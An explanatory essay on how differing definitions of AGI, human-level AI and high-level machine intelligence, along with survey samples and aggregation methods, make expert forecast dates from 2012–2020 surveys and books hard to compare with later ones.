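# How changing definitions of AGI affect comparisons between forecasts of 2014–2020 and later ones

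## What a forecast date refers to

For more than fifty years, researchers have tried to forecast when machines will match human intelligence. The earliest poll that Müller and Bostrom (2016) list in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* dates from 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how long it would be before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". Later forecasters have used the terms human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and, for AI far beyond people in nearly every field, superintelligence. None of these terms has a settled meaning, so a forecast year is of little use until the reader knows what is supposed to happen in it.

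Two well-known surveys show how comparing forecast dates can mislead. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, the median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report an autumn 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, whose combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047. Experts appear to have pushed the date back by seven years during a decade of very fast progress.

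The usual account, however, is the opposite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes expert forecasts as having moved "from mid-century toward the near term". Surveys that kept a single definition support this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2061 for the 2016 round of the Grace survey and 2042 for the December 2024 round.

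The wording of the two questions explains most of the difference between the forecast dates. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a ...". Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Both events are called AGI, but they are different. The surveys also had different respondents, which matters too. Even specialists confuse the two definitions. Sarma and colleagues use the "every task" meaning in their summary, then in a later chapter attach the "most human professions" wording to a result from the Grace survey. Its authors disclose that language models drafted most of that review, but people make the same mistake.

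### The 50% year and the curve behind it

Suppose someone states the probability that the milestone will have happened by 2030, by 2040, by 2050 and so on. Plotting these probabilities against the years gives a cumulative probability curve. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The 50% year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%.

A forecaster with a 50% year of 2047 thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as it is to happen later, perhaps much later, or never, so the common reading of that year as "when the experts expect it" is slightly inaccurate. The curve behind the 2047 figure is very spread out. It reaches 10% by 2027, and in Adamczewski's (2024) reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, it passes 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. Adamczewski advises against quoting the middle year at all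 and would rather see two points on the curve.

A group forecast also requires combining individual answers, and the two surveys differ in how they do this too. Müller and Bostrom asked each person for three years (the 10%, 50% and 90% years) and took the median of the answers. The mean works badly because a respondent can answer "5000" and nobody can offset that with a date in the distant past. Their mean 50% year was 2081, four decades after the median. The gap is larger in the 2023 data, where Adamczewski's tables give a mean answer of 1,310 years from the survey and a median of 20.

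Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the probabilities for each calendar year. If three forecasters give 80%, 50% and 10% for 2045, the average is about 47%. The group's curve therefore reaches 50% a little after 2045, even though the middle forecaster's 50% year is 2045.

This arithmetic probably explains some of the gap between 2040 and 2047. The 2023 respondents who, like Müller and Bostrom's, had to name years for given probabilities gave a median of 20 years, or about 2043. That is closer to 2040 but still later, so the method of counting can't explain the whole gap.

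### What a definition has to settle

Definitions of AGI and its relatives differ on at least seven points.

- Share of tasks. The bar may be most human work, 90% of it, or all of it, and with "all" the date is that of the slowest task. The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used "every or almost every task", which forgives a few stragglers.
- Human comparator. This can be a typical person, the median paid worker in the job, someone in the top tenth of the profession, or the best person alive. A program that drafts contracts as well as a middling lawyer matches the median and falls short of the top tenth.
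- Cost. A machine that does an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary is good enough under Müller and Bostrom's wording, which has no price in it, and fails under that of Grace and colleagues.
- Physical work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, includes competent cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among his tests. A definition that covers only remote work at a computer leaves the kitchen out.
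- One system or many. A thousand specialised programs might between them cover every job, though none of them could change jobs.
- Laboratory or use. A company may have a capable system in-house well before employers anywhere rely on one.
- The judge. Someone has to decide that the event has happened, whether that is the forecaster in her own head, a forecasting site with written conditions, a panel of experts or a company's board.

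The definitions can't be ranked neatly from loose to strict. Grace and colleagues' definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's on share of tasks and on cost, but looser on two other points. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI is a single machine, whereas Grace and colleagues write of "machines", so several specialised machines could meet their definition together. Müller and Bostrom also asked when HLMI would exist, whereas Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility. For their survey's narrower tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the thing within a year if it chose to. A world could therefore in principle meet the 2023 definition and fail the older one, though probably few respondents read the wording that closely, and the change from "most" to "every" surely matters more.

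Other words are vague. Müller and Bostrom concede that they perhaps should have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is. The complaint is fair, because a typical human cannot do surgery or fly an airliner. The phrase presumably means a typical member of the profession, which is a much higher standard.

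Forecasts can seem to disagree when one dates a capability's arrival in the laboratory and another dates its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it begins to affect society measurably. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

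What a forecast date refers to also depends on how the outcome will be judged. Forecasting sites need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when a question counts as answered. Sarma and colleagues think that requiring something checkable narrows the target and so probably makes those sites' dates earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method for one question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), on how fast AI would progress by 2030. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later pick each scenario. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which is a forecast of the panel's later opinions. The institute's report first gave such figures as plain probabilities and changed the wording after critics objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows.

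Those who decide whether AGI has been reached have sometimes had a financial stake in the answer. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board declare that the company had reached AGI, which would have cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the companies added a check by independent experts in October 2025 and replaced the whole mechanism with fixed dates in April 2026.

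If AGI is defined loosely enough, its arrival date falls in the past. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% answered that it already exists. The poll is small, and its definition does not require the system to do most or all tasks, sets no limit on cost and leaves out manual work.

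### Generality and level of ability

Marcus objects to measuring AGI by counting jobs. If companies replaced every job one at a time, with a separate system for each, he would call the result impressive but not general, because of the word's original purpose.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on technology and security, but it drew little notice. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title *Real AI*, which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the same phrase. Goertzel (2011) explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he preferred it to "strong AI" because the opposite of strong is weak, and "weak" seemed a silly description of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess extremely well. The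 philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a claim about machines having minds.

A system's level of ability is how well it does its task, and its generality is the range of different problems it can handle. Deep Blue was superb at chess but had almost no generality, while a ten-year-old child is mediocre at almost everything but can attempt nearly all of it. Goertzel separates "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence". His early description of AGI, which *agi (disambiguation)* reproduces, refers to no human standard and describes a system that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, can learn to solve new ones, and has some self-understanding and self-control.

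Human-level ability was part of the idea from the start. Gubrud had in mind systems that rival or surpass the human brain, and Goertzel describes his book as being about broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". But the word Legg picked marked the contrast with narrow programs, and the emphasis shifted to human level later. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, Legg too had come to see human performance as the natural reference point by 2023. DeepMind's 2024 "Levels of AGI" scheme classifies systems as narrow or general on one axis and by tiers of human skill on the other.

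The question "when will there be AGI?" has at least two readings. AGI may mean one system that can learn an unfamiliar job, if the emphasis is on generality, or machines that outperform professionals, if the emphasis is on level of performance. These could arrive decades apart, in either order.

### One forecaster, three dates

Take an invented forecaster, Maria, whose beliefs about AI stay fixed. Three people ask her for a 50% year. The first wants to know when machines will be able to do most desk jobs as well as a typical worker, whatever the cost. The second asks about every job, manual ones included, done better and more cheaply than any human worker could do it. The third asks when employers will actually use machines of that second kind for most work. Her probabilities look like this:

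| Event | By 2032 | By 2045 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do most desk jobs, at any cost | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Employers use such machines for most work | 2% | 25% | 50% |

Her answers of 2032, 2045 and 2060 are consistent. Each event in the table includes the one above it, so further down the table, the percentages in a column can't be higher and the 50% years can't be earlier.

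A survey's combined forecasts may not be consistent with each other, even when the definitions are logically related. "Every task" should not be achieved before any single task it includes. Yet in the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for "every task" was 24 years away, while the forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away. Different respondents answered the two questions, and it is debatable whether a problem that no mathematician has yet solved counts as a task for "human workers".

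Suppose Maria forecasts 2045 for one definition of AGI and 2032 for another. If a newspaper prints the first date one year and the second the next, both under the heading "AGI", its readers will conclude that she has brought her forecast forward by thirteen years, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

A published date can also move later when the forecaster has come to expect the event sooner. Suppose Maria does change her mind, but still places the second event thirteen years after the first. In 2013 she answers 2040 for the first event, which implies 2053 for the second. In 2023 she answers 2047 for the second. She now expects that event six years sooner than she did in 2013, although the published date is seven years later. The same could be true of the two real surveys. But the thirteen-year gap is made up, and Müller and Bostrom never asked their respondents about "every task", so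 the real gap between the two definitions has to be estimated from other evidence.

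## How expert surveys from 2012 to 2019 defined the milestone

One way to estimate that gap is to check whether surveys with stricter definitions produced later dates. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers ran at least five surveys in which AI experts gave probabilities of reaching the milestone by particular years. Four of them used a definition newly written for that survey.

### Polls before 2012

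Müller and Bostrom tried to word their questions so that readers could compare the answers with those of earlier polls. The earlier pollsters had asked about rather different events, though. Michie's respondents in 1972 estimated how long computers would take to show adult human intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom reproduce five points from his graph: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people and not percentages. If so, about seven in ten of those who answered expected to wait fifty years or more. The median of fifty years in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) fits that reading. (AI Impacts is a research project that collects AI forecasts and also runs surveys of its own.)

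In 2006 the audience at AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, voted on when machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The phrase echoes the 1955 proposal for the original Dartmouth workshop. This standard is very demanding because it includes abilities that employers don't pay for, and the answers were correspondingly late. Of 123 people, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

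Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference about several milestones separately. The median years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam (the level of a nine-year-old), 2040 for passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. A journalist could fairly call any of these human-level AI, and the choice would change the reported date by up to fifteen years. Respondents also disagreed more about the order of the milestones than the medians suggest. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they agreed little on which would come first, except that AI beyond human level would not precede the others.

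Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 conference participants about "human-level machine intelligence" without defining it, and the median answer was 2050. Müller and Bostrom call this group a bit more guarded than Baum's, despite a large overlap between the two. But Baum's 2040 was for the Turing test, so the ten-year difference may be due to the different milestones rather than greater caution.

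Other polls defined the milestone differently. AI Impacts lists a set of interviews from 2011–2012 about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, with a median of 2035. It notes that such AI might well arrive before fully human-level AI. It also lists a 2005 survey about machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain", with a median of 2085.

### Müller and Bostrom's new term

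Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and even "artificial intelligence" because these terms would have tied their questionnaire to particular groups or opinions in the field. They also rejected "human-level intelligence" because they found the idea elusive and some respondents resist it. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it only by what the machine can do. They thought that a machine meeting this definition would very likely also pass the Turing test.

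Their later regret about leaving "most" unspecified was justified. If "most professions" means more than half of all kinds of job, a rare trade counts as much as driving or shop work. If it means the professions most working people have, a machine that could do a fairly short list of common jobs might qualify.

They sent the questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption.

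| Group | Answered | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 |

Three of the four groups put the even chance at 2048 or later. The overall median is nevertheless 2040, largely because the people from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers. AI Impacts expects such people to lean towards early dates, since optimists are more likely to take up AGI research and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. On the other hand, they work on the problem most directly. For a comparison with later surveys of mainstream AI researchers, the 2050 of the most-cited authors is probably the better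 baseline, although it rests on only 29 people. (AI Impacts' table has 2040 for this group, but Müller and Bostrom's own paper has 2050.)

People who thought the idea was confused may have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether such people were underrepresented. Respondents could also tick "never", which seven did for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. The medians exclude these answers.

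The follow-up question about superintelligence was also worded more loosely than the term suggests. It described machines that greatly surpass every human in "most professions", whereas Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence by performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The median respondent put the chance of such machines at 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty.

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts expect AI to reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50, but they had asked respondents about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. Such a machine could still be hopeless at the rest, so the conclusion describes a harder milestone than the one respondents dated.

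### Every task, better and more cheaply

The "every task" definition that Grace's team still used in 2023 dates from 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey whose population was everyone who published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) responded.

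Writers who quote the definition usually leave out its instruction to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the full text that respondents read. If "every task" included sitting on a jury, the milestone might never arrive, however capable machines became.

Grace and colleagues write in their supplement that they tried to capture the common ideas of "human-level AI" and "general AI", starting from Müller and Bostrom's definition. They call their own definition "more demanding" and reason that earlier surveys, which often used less demanding notions, should "(all other things being equal)" have produced earlier dates. According to AI Impacts, where Grace and Salvatier worked, the team changed the definition because it feared that people had taken the older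 one to mean a relatively low level of performance.

The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. Some respondents instead forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL), and gave far later dates. AI Impacts found it surprising that forecasts had moved later after several years of fast progress in machine learning, but less so given the new definition.

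In the same survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a combined 50% date 30 years away, while those who had taken it in North America gave one 74 years away, though both groups had read the same definition of HLMI. This 44-year gap between authors at the same conferences is larger than any difference between the headline results of the five surveys, so even a modest change in who answers could hide the effect of a changed definition.

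### Walsh's return to the older wording

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, suspected that the AGI conference-goers had made Müller and Bostrom's date earlier. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he therefore used their definition but surveyed different people. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, he collected answers from 200 authors at two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He gives no response rate for either group, and he sent questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least a hundred replies. Another 548 people answered through a link in an article on the news site The Conversation.

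The AI experts' median year for a 50% chance of the milestone was 2061, and the roboticists' was 2065. Readers of The Conversation gave 2039, close to the 2040 given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The experts' dates were more than twenty years later than the 2012–13 date for the same definition, although Walsh had thought that the recent successes of deep learning might bring them nearer. Compared with the date from Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, the increase is only 11 years for the AI experts and 15 for the roboticists, so much of the overall increase seems to come from the AGI group, as Walsh suspected.

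His questionnaire also differed in ways that could affect the date. Respondents chose from a short list (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never"), and Walsh interpolated the medians, so 2061 and 2065 are estimates between 2050 and 2075. His experts' medians for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are later than the last year on the list, so they must depend on how he treated "after 2100". Before the question about HLMI, respondents had judged the risk of automation for each of seventy occupations, which may have made them think of jobs that machines could not yet do. But the non-experts did the same exercise, and their median was still 2039.

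The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had similar doubts about Müller and Bostrom's sample. In March 2016 he polled 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, of whom 80 (41%) replied. According to Walsh, Etzioni asked about superintelligence, meaning an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and offered only four answers. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". These results don't contradict Müller and Bostrom's, because someone who expected machines to manage most professions by 2040 and superintelligence by 2060 would have chosen "more than 25 years". Walsh thinks it is very difficult to draw many conclusions from the comparison.

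### The "almost identical" question and the year 2057

Grace and colleagues had surveyed only machine-learning researchers, so they used Walsh's results to check whether other AI experts thought differently. They describe Walsh's question as "almost identical to ours", compare his figures of 2061 and 2065 with 2057 from their own survey, and conclude that their findings on HLMI hold for experts outside machine learning.

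The 2057 is puzzling at first, because their headline result of 45 years from 2016 gives 2061. The two figures come from different calculations on the same survey. For the 45 years, the team averaged individual curves, as it did again in 2023. Some of the respondents had named the years for given probabilities, while others had given probabilities for set years, which tends to produce later dates. The 2057, as AI Impacts explains it, is the plain median answer of the people who named years, as respondents in earlier surveys had done. That median was 40 years. (Forty years from 2016 is strictly 2056, which is the year AI Impacts uses in its comparison of surveys.)

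Methodologically, 2057 is the right figure to compare with Walsh's, since he also asked for years and took medians. The definitions are harder to compare, because Grace and colleagues say in their supplement that theirs is more demanding than the one Walsh borrowed, but in the main text they treat his question as nearly the same as their own.

The agreement between Walsh's survey and the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is hard to reconcile with the claim that a stricter definition made the 2016 forecast later than Müller and Bostrom's. If respondents pay attention to wording, Walsh's experts would have given a date later than 2061 for "every task". That would make them more cautious than the machine-learning researchers, and the agreement between the surveys would be partly a coincidence. If respondents mostly ignore the wording and give a date for some general idea of human-level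 AI, then the questions were almost identical in practice, but the stricter definition can't explain the later 2016 forecast.

### Thresholds as shares of tasks

The next two teams replaced "most" and "every" with percentages. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses (40%). One of the three conferences was a gathering on human-level AI that included that year's AGI conference, and its attendees again gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

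The authors used "transformative AI" to mean AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. They left this term and all the usual names for AGI out of the questionnaire. Respondents instead estimated when AI could feasibly perform a given share of "human tasks" at or above the level of a typical human. The questionnaire defined these as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". A task is smaller than a job, so in the authors' example, AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer.

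They also asked the question in two versions. In one, any number of AI systems could reach the threshold collectively, each built for its own task or class of tasks. In the other, a single "broadly capable" system had to reach it. The median answers were as follows.

| Share of paid human tasks | Many systems together | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | not asked |
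| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the predicted wait for a collection of systems. Requiring a single system added seven or eight years at the 90% level. At 99% it made no difference to the median, although the combined curves put the single system about six years later. The number of respondents whose answers were interpreted as "never" rose from five for 50% of tasks to fifteen for 99%.

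These figures are the best evidence in the five surveys that experts can adjust their forecasts when the threshold changes, because the same people dated all the milestones. However, the questions appeared in ascending order, from 50% to 99%, and someone who has just answered "25 years" for 90% of tasks will naturally write a larger number for 99%. The order of the questions may therefore partly explain the size of the gaps between the answers.

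The vocabulary changed again between versions of this research. The earlier subtitle was "An Expert Survey", but in the journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) describe the work as a survey of "AI practitioners". A reader who searched only for forecasts of AGI could easily miss either version.

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted all 2,652 researchers with papers at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) conferences and received 524 responses (20%). Only 289 people, about 11% of those contacted, gave usable forecasts of the main milestone.

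The phrase "every or almost every task" comes from the abstract of the paper on the 2019 survey. The main sample answered a more precise question, which defined "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, each better than the median person paid to do it in 2019. Respondents could think of the tasks listed in the Occupational Information Network, a database of what current occupations involve. As in 2016, they were asked to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans.

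This wording is less vague than Müller and Bostrom's. It replaces "most" with a percentage of a known list, and the "typical human" with someone who does the work for a living. Fixing the comparison in 2019 also keeps the standard from rising if workers later become more productive. The wording is still ambiguous about how to weight tasks, since a task that few people do appears to count as much as one that millions do.

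The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the 2016 answers with their new method and got 2058. They found no significant difference between the two curves and describe researchers' views as stable. But their milestone no longer required machines to do every task or to be cheaper than people. By Grace and colleagues' reasoning, this should have brought the date closer. Stable dates for an easier event could mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. Only a small group from the 2016 survey saw the old wording again. The change is easy to overlook because Zhang and colleagues use HLMI both for their own "human-level" milestone and for the "high-level" one of 2016.

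### Did stricter definitions go with later dates?

The table compares the five surveys on the features where definitions of AGI differ. None excluded manual work as such, and in all of them respondents judged for themselves what would satisfy the definition. The last column gives the 50% year and, in brackets, how many years away it was at the time of the survey.

| Survey | Share of work | Human standard | Must be cheaper? | One system or many | Exists or feasible | 50% year |
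|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | Typical human | No | One | Exists | 2040 (about 27 years); most-cited authors 2050 (37) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | Many allowed | Feasible | 2061 (45); plain median 2057 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Most professions | Typical human | No | One | Exists | AI experts 2061 (44); roboticists 2065 (48) |
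| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | Typical human | No | Many; one | Feasible | 2043 (25); about 2050 (32.5) |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | Typical human | No | Many; one | Feasible | 2068 (50) for both |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median human paid to do the task | No | Many allowed | Exists | 2060 (41) |

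Between the surveys of 2012–13 and 2016, the definition became stricter and the even chance moved from about 27 years away to 45, as Grace and colleagues predicted. Walsh's survey does not fit this pattern. His definition was as loose as Müller and Bostrom's, but his AI experts gave the same date as the headline date for "every task". The pattern is also weaker without the AGI conference-goers. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors placed the looser milestone 37 years away, and the plain median for the stricter one in 2016 was 40 years. This three-year gap means very little because one of the two groups had only 29 people.

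The 2018 and 2019 surveys produced different forecasts even where their definitions nearly matched. Both asked when machines would collectively manage about 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and neither set a limit on cost. The median forecast in 2018 was 25 years, and the combined forecast in 2019 was 41 years. Zhang's wording is somewhat stricter, since the machines must outdo the median paid worker rather than equal a typical human, but that difference seems too small to explain a sixteen-year gap. The 2018 sample included attendees of the human-level AI conference, who gave early dates. The 2018 survey also had all respondents name years for given probabilities, whereas Zhang's team had some do this and others give probabilities for set years, then combined the answers. In the 2019 survey, the people who named years gave much shorter timelines than the others.

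In 2018, people who answered several questions gave later dates for stricter definitions, but surveys with stricter definitions did not consistently report later dates than other surveys. The wording may affect experts' answers, with differences in samples and methods large enough to hide the effect. Or most experts may have a rough date for human-level AI in mind and adjust it only when they see two thresholds in the same questionnaire. These five surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the respondents changed nearly every time the definition did. A better test would randomly assign different wordings to members of one sample.

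## How the books and interviews of 2014–2020 used the terms

Most respondents to the expert surveys were shown a definition when they named a year. The public mostly encountered these forecasts in popular books, whose authors mixed survey results with their own guesses and often described the event in different words.

### Five books and their dates

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers two events that are easily confused. One is the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The other is the arrival of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. The best-known date, 2040, is for HLMI. It comes from a poll that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran, telling respondents in the invitation that the book would use their answers. The poll gives no year for superintelligence,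 only the chance that it follows HLMI within two or thirty years. Bostrom thought the respondents had put too little probability on HLMI arriving late, so 2040 isn't quite his own forecast.

The title of Toby Walsh's *2062* (2018) comes from his 2017 survey, in which AI experts gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061. Walsh had reused Müller and Bostrom's definition, so the date is for a machine that can carry out most professions. In its description of the book, the publisher promises machines as intelligent as people, which is a stronger claim.

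In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark defines AGI as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. This is stricter than "most professions" because a machine must match humans at every cognitive task, but it leaves out manual work. Tegmark's date of 2045 is the median answer from a poll of AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. He puts little weight on it because some of them guessed hundreds of years or more.

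The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he usually refuses to predict when superintelligent AI will arrive, partly because he sees no clear threshold. He thinks machines will probably become superhuman at medical research, company planning and agile movement well before any one system is superhuman at everything. He does give a figure of about eighty years, which he calls more cautious than the typical researcher's. But the surveys of researchers had asked about human-level AI, so his figure may be longer partly because he had a harder event in mind.

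In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord relies on the 2016 survey by Grace's team, which gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. He quotes the condition that machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so readers can see which event the dates refer to.

Of these dates, only Bostrom's and Walsh's share a definition, and they came from different kinds of researchers. In order of publication, the dates are 2040, 2045, 2062, about 2100 and 2061, but they don't establish that experts lost confidence during the 2010s.

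### Martin Ford's eighteen guesses

For *Architects of Intelligence*, the futurist Martin Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs between February and August 2018. He asked each to guess the year by which "human-level AI" had an even chance of arriving. Five declined, and sixteen of the other eighteen answered anonymously. The two who went on the record, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200), gave the earliest and latest guesses.

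The mean of the eighteen years is 2099, 81 years after 2018. Four people named 2040 or earlier, and nine named 2098 or later. Nobody chose a year between 2041 and 2067, although in most expert surveys of the 2010s, the year given a 50% chance fell in that range. Thirteen of the guesses are a multiple of ten years from 2018, such as 50, 100 or 150, so they were probably rough impressions.

Ford calls his average of 2099 "quite pessimistic" compared with other surveys, whose results he says cluster between 2040 and 2050, but he is comparing a mean with medians. Müller and Bostrom's mean was 2081, 18 years before his. Their median was 2040, 53 years before the median of Ford's guesses, which is 2093 (halfway between the ninth and tenth). Ford's interviewees gave later dates on either measure, but the gap is about three times as large with medians.

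Ford suggests that the other surveys may have included people from outside AI research. His own group was hand-picked and small enough that one person's answer could change the mean a lot. Without Brooks's answer, the mean would be 2093.

The mean also leaves out people who thought the date unknowable, which makes the group look more certain than it was. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Ford that it was "useless to guess a date because we have no clue". He said only that human-level AI would not arrive in the next few years.

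### What the guests meant by AGI

In his glossary, Ford describes AGI as "a true thinking machine" and treats the term as more or less synonymous with human-level AI. His examples are characters from films and television, including HAL (the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*) and Mr. Data (the android in *Star Trek*). He writes that all of them could pass the Turing test by conversing like a human. Data has a humanlike body but HAL does not, so the examples don't settle whether AGI needs physical skill.

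When Ford asked what stood in the way of AGI, Brooks began with dexterity. He had recently put together some IKEA furniture, which took about 200 separate handling tasks. He thought one of his company's robots might manage a rough version of one of them after months of work in a restricted setting. He also wanted a machine to remember its experiences, know that today is a different day from yesterday, and work towards long-term goals. He said an AGI equivalent to a human has "got to have that full awareness", by which he seems to have meant a grasp of time and surroundings more than consciousness.

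Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, named milestones that don't require a body: learning abstract concepts, transferring knowledge to unfamiliar fields, understanding language better and manipulating symbols. He could also imagine phenomenally intelligent machines that would not seem conscious to people. David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-winning Watson system, wanted to build a machine that could learn and reason through language much as people do.

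Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, listed some achievements that would convince him AGI was getting close. One was a single program that could handle language and vision, play board games and cross the street. Another was learning to recognise a new object from one example. The last was a robot that could build a copy of itself, an ability that none of the expert surveys of the 2010s required. Etzioni called these achievements stepping stones, so they don't define AGI, but they show how broad his idea of it was.

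Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thought AGI might take 50 years or 100. His list of unsolved problems included giving machines motivations that make them behave properly around people. A forecaster who includes good behaviour in the definition of AGI will expect it later than one who includes only ability.

Ford's conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, shows most clearly how much a forecast date could depend on the question asked. Hinton accepted Ford's definition of AGI as an AI that can reason in a general way, like a human, but objected to the usual picture of individual machines getting steadily smarter at everything. He expected neural networks to be far better than people at some things while still much worse at others, and he thought very advanced intelligence would take communities of systems that share what they learn. When Ford asked instead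 about a machine as intelligent as a person overall, Hinton replied that he didn't expect a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data, and that general reasoning was a long way off.

Ford then asked about something narrower, a two-hour Turing test that either one system or a community of systems could take. Hinton, who had not given a range until then, saw a reasonable chance of success somewhere between 10 and 100 years away and a very small chance before the end of the next decade. He also saw a big chance that nuclear war or an engineered disease would wipe out humanity within the century. If his guess is among the anonymous ones, readers cannot tell whether it refers to general reasoning or to a two-hour conversation.

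These differences make the average hard to interpret. Kurzweil and Brooks could have given Ford the years 2029 and 2200 even if both expected convincing conversation in 2029 and a dexterous, aware machine in 2200, because each could have answered for the milestone he thought of as AGI. The average of their answers is about 2115, a year in which neither would have expected either milestone.

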